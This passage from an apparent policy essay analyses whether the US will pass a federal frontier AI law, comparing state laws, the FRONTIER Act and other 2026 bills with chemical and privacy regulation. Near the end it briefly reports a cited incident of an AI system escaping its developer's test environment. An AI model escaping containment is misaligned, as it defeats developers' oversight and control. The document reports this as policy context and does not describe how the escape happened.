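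European leaders would like American law to move towards theirs, and they have resumed pressing for a global agreement on AI since the Democrats won Congress in November. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees working with Congress as a chance to discuss an agreement, though she expects it to take time. The Commission is also raising the subject at the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. These are requests, and the EU has not made market access depend on accepting them.

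## State AI laws and the prospect of a federal one

The EU has not made access to its market depend on American AI law, so any push for a federal law has to come from inside the United States. If AI follows the course that chemicals took, companies facing state laws will ask Congress to override those laws, and Congress will agree only once the companies accept real federal duties. Republicans spent much of 2025 trying to override state AI laws without imposing such duties.

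### Preemption with nothing in exchange

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year compromise with Ted Cruz, the chairman of the Commerce Committee, then abandoned it and moved to delete the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so Congress is unlikely to find an easier way to preempt state AI laws.

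Republicans were circulating similar language again by November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill but had to drop it. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said a compromise might leave states some of their powers because both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

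President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. An executive order can't cancel a state law, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. This one has had little effect on the laws on frontier developers. California's took effect three weeks after the order, and New York and Illinois completed theirs in 2026.

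None of these attempts would have replaced the state safety rules with a federal one. The chemical industry had to agree to pay EPA's fees before enough Democrats would accept preemption.

### The bills of 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that did offer something in exchange for preempting state laws. It would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), while requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. It would also have written into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

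The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes the draft bill as the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. LawAI, a legal think tank, judged the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but said Congress shouldn't pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

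The sponsors spent seven weeks collecting comments and narrowed the preemption, according to a statement on the press-release site Capitol Releases. On 23 July they introduced the revised text as the FRONTIER Act, joined by two more members from each party. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the separate text that senators were working on by September.

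| Proposal | What it would put in place | State laws it would displace | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Public safety frameworks and a permanent CAISI | Rules on developing AI models, for three years | Draft; the FRONTIER Act reworks its frontier provisions |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Frameworks, audits, incident reports and emergency orders | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | In House committee |
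| Senate draft, September | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models | State AI laws | Draft |

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would require anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on it and tell the government about serious incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to follow a public framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and hire an independent auditor every year. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need a licensed outside body to assess continuously whether their safeguards were good enough.

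A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would write the rules and license the assessors. If the commerce secretary found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary could suspend it for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days at a time after a full one. States could no longer impose their own versions of these duties, and the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply their general laws.

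So the bill would give Americans stronger protection than the state laws it displaces. Suppose the imaginary San Francisco company with $4 billion in revenue has spent $5 billion on AI in three years. Its framework promised a new assessment within 30 days of someone finding a way around its filters, and the company was 20 days late.

- Under SB 53, it owes at most $1 million for the violation.
- Under the FRONTIER Act, it owes up to $1 million for each day, or $20 million.

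Federal officials could also require every framework to contain such a promise, while California would need a new law to do so. But with revenue below $5 billion, the company wouldn't need an outside body to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

Two features of the bill have parallels in the history of TSCA. First, the assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer could argue that a model's help with drug discovery justifies considerable risk. Congress removed a similar weighing of benefits against harm from EPA's risk findings in 2016. Second, the secretary would bear the burden of proof when a developer contests an emergency order. Models would not need approval before release, so a model would stay on sale unless the government acted.

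The bill might also produce a weak regulator. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, predicts that the new office will be unprepared and short of resources, and notes that the office could raise the thresholds for coverage but never lower them. Trahan's summary mentions no fees on developers, whereas fees made the chemical bargain worthwhile for Democrats.

Other bipartisan bills would give the job to different departments. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test advanced models, while Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want a "kill switch" in every powerful model and would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. In September, none of these bills had enough support to pass. That month, LegiScan's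 *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the FRONTIER Act since its referral to committee. The act will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first.

### What companies and campaigners ask for

Investors have called for preemption most openly. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, has received $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), the network believes that regulation entrenches big companies and helps China, and that one federal law should override state laws.

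In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI proposed a more specific arrangement, suggesting that California treat a developer as complying with state law if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This is a rare case of an American company asking an American government to recognise a European rule. But OpenAI wanted signing the code to replace Californian duties, and it had no need to impose the code on rivals that hadn't signed it.

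Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban in 2025. When it endorsed SB 53 that September, it said that a federal law would be better than a patchwork of state laws, but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington acted. Its own draft of a federal law has damaged its reputation among safety campaigners. After Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October 2026, Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Within days the company promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

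Safety groups want federal standards on top of the state laws. In a 16 September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and a federal floor that states could exceed. Campaigners disagree about how much to concede. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, backs the FRONTIER Act. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to its preemption of state laws and its lack of a channel for whistleblowers.

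In November 2026 the two leading developers also proposed to slow themselves down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The same day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise them only as safeguards improve. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) replies that this measure is easy to game.

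These are offers of self-restraint, like Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. But unlike a pledge to run safer plants, an agreement among competitors to slow down may break antitrust law. Chatbot subscribers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over their leaders' support for a slowdown. According to the Associated Press report on that case (September 2026), Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver, while Altman thought safety work needn't wait for one. At least one large developer therefore has a reason to want antitrust relief from Washington, which the chemical companies never needed.

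The chemical industry was more guarded about preemption than AI companies, which have asked for it from the start. When the industry began supporting a federal law in 2009, the ACC left preemption out of its ten principles. In both industries, general support for "a federal law" revealed little about the terms companies would accept. Denison thought the Democrats' 2012 bill met all ten of the ACC's principles, but the ACC still opposed it. Anthropic's leaked draft likewise showed the company's terms more clearly than its speeches had.

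The ACC also shifted its position just after Democrats had taken Congress and the White House. It then held out, and Republicans won the House a year later. AI developers who hold out now would be betting on the 2028 elections.

### The November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Hashim (2026), writing the next morning in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought they might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives.

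The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in the first months of 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing, official approval for the most powerful models and narrower preemption. If Congress did require approval, American law would be stricter than the AI Act on that point, much as the Lautenberg Act is stricter than REACH on new chemicals.

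Despite their large victory, Democrats would need four Republicans to join their 56 senators to overcome a filibuster. Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that the president can also veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so on Hashim's figures Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. In September Trump called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Hashim thinks the defeat may change his mind, but admits that nothing about Trump is certain.

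It is also unclear what voters asked for. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, while Hashim judges that AI decided few votes outside some local races. Both can be right, because a voter can care about an issue and still vote the same way as before. Candidates campaigned mostly on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale. Voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 local measures on data centres, but those results are better evidence of their views on power lines and water than of their views on whether a model could help someone grow a virus.

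Campaign money probably matters more for a frontier bill. Gage counts $44.4 million spent by committees that favour regulation and $27.9 million by those against it. Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina. Members of Congress who feared that network in 2025 have less reason to now.

Bipartisan work has continued since the vote. On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline for what the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) calls "sweeping, bipartisan AI safety legislation."

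### Whether the conditions of 2016 are present

Conflicting state laws drove the chemical industry to Congress, but state laws on frontier AI hardly conflict. Scott Peters, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, speaks of avoiding a "fifty-state patchwork" in the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (2026), but only three states had passed frontier AI laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. CSIS found that the modest state bills, which mirror what companies already do, became law, while the most demanding ones failed. A developer can comply with all three laws by reporting every incident within the shortest deadline and hiring the auditor that Illinois requires. The Ohio solvent company had no such option, because a ban in one state could force it to change its product everywhere.

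State laws on hiring software, chatbots and other uses of AI vary more. But the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate those uses, so companies would still have to comply with differing state laws.

Customers are not pushing AI companies to seek a federal law either. Walmart made suppliers drop chemicals that no regulator had banned, and chemical companies wanted an official safety ruling they could show the retailer. Companies that buy AI models ask about data protection and reliability, but none seems to have made tests for catastrophic risk a condition of buying.

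Developers do fear lawsuits, but over a different harm. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, and other families have sued other chatbot companies. Juries could make such cases expensive. The FRONTIER Act would still allow these suits, just as the 2016 act left people harmed by chemicals free to sue, so a developer that mainly fears juries would gain little from it.

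The AI industry is split more openly than the chemical industry was. DuPont and Dow argued with the ACC's hardliners in private, but Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, while OpenAI's president was funding Leading the Future. The AI split helps reformers because no single trade association can speak for the companies against a bill. But chemical companies eventually agreed on one position that Dooley could negotiate over for years, and AI companies have nobody in that role.

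Both parties want a stronger federal body, although they haven't agreed which one. EPA had administered TSCA for forty years, and its failures were well known, whereas CAISI is new and has no power to regulate. The 2026 bills would variously assign the work to the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. Trahan wants it done at Commerce, in public view, rather than inside the national security agencies. The argument over the June order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline also points toward a stronger federal role. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe only through the emergency procedure, which would protect developers from sudden orders. That protection may matter more to them than relief from SB 53.

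The last condition, that neither party can pass a bill alone, holds. In 2015 Republicans had 54 senators, too few to act alone, so they accepted changes that Carper and other Democrats wanted. In 2027 Democrats will be under pressure to offer some preemption, which Republicans have asked for above all. But there is no president who wants a law. Obama's EPA published its own principles for reform in 2009, and he signed the act in 2016.

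Unlike chemicals in those years, AI has also had a series of alarming recent events. Another sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited an AI system's escape from its developer's test environment that same week. The campaigners' September letter refers to a summer of incidents. Such events can speed up a law, but they also make it harder for staff to spend three years trading clauses in private, which is how the chemical bill got its votes.

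### Privacy, where Congress never acted

Privacy law is the best reason to doubt that state laws lead to a federal one. The GDPR took effect in May 2018. A month later California passed its Consumer Privacy Act, which gave people the right to see and delete the data companies hold on them, and in 2020 its voters added a dedicated privacy agency like those in Europe. Virginia's 2021 law took the terms "controller" and "processor" from the GDPR. About 20 states now have general privacy laws, but Congress still hasn't passed one.

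The domestic explanation would have predicted a federal privacy law. After 2018, large technology companies asked for a single federal law to replace the state ones, and in July 2022 a House committee approved a bipartisan bill by 53 votes to 2. The bill never reached the floor. Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected that it would weaken California's protections, and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak. In 2024 Cantwell negotiated a new version with the House committee's Republican chair, but Republican leaders stopped it.

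Industry support for preemption and a bipartisan bill are therefore not enough to produce a federal law. The state privacy laws were similar enough that companies could build one system to satisfy most of them, so they could tolerate having no federal law. Chemical companies couldn't satisfy state bans with a single system. State laws on frontier AI are even more alike than the privacy laws, so in this respect AI looks much more like privacy than like chemicals.

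Congress has a similar record on social media. *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton, who warns that the debate after 2016 produced no meaningful federal regulation and left judges and juries to deal with the platforms.

Some of the same people will decide on AI. Cantwell, now the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, is in line to chair it again in January. In a Senate floor speech in September, she called for strong federal standards with independent testing, and Roll Call reports that she opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak. Boxer held much the same position when she kept the chemical bill in committee for more than a year. The bill moved only after she lost the chair.
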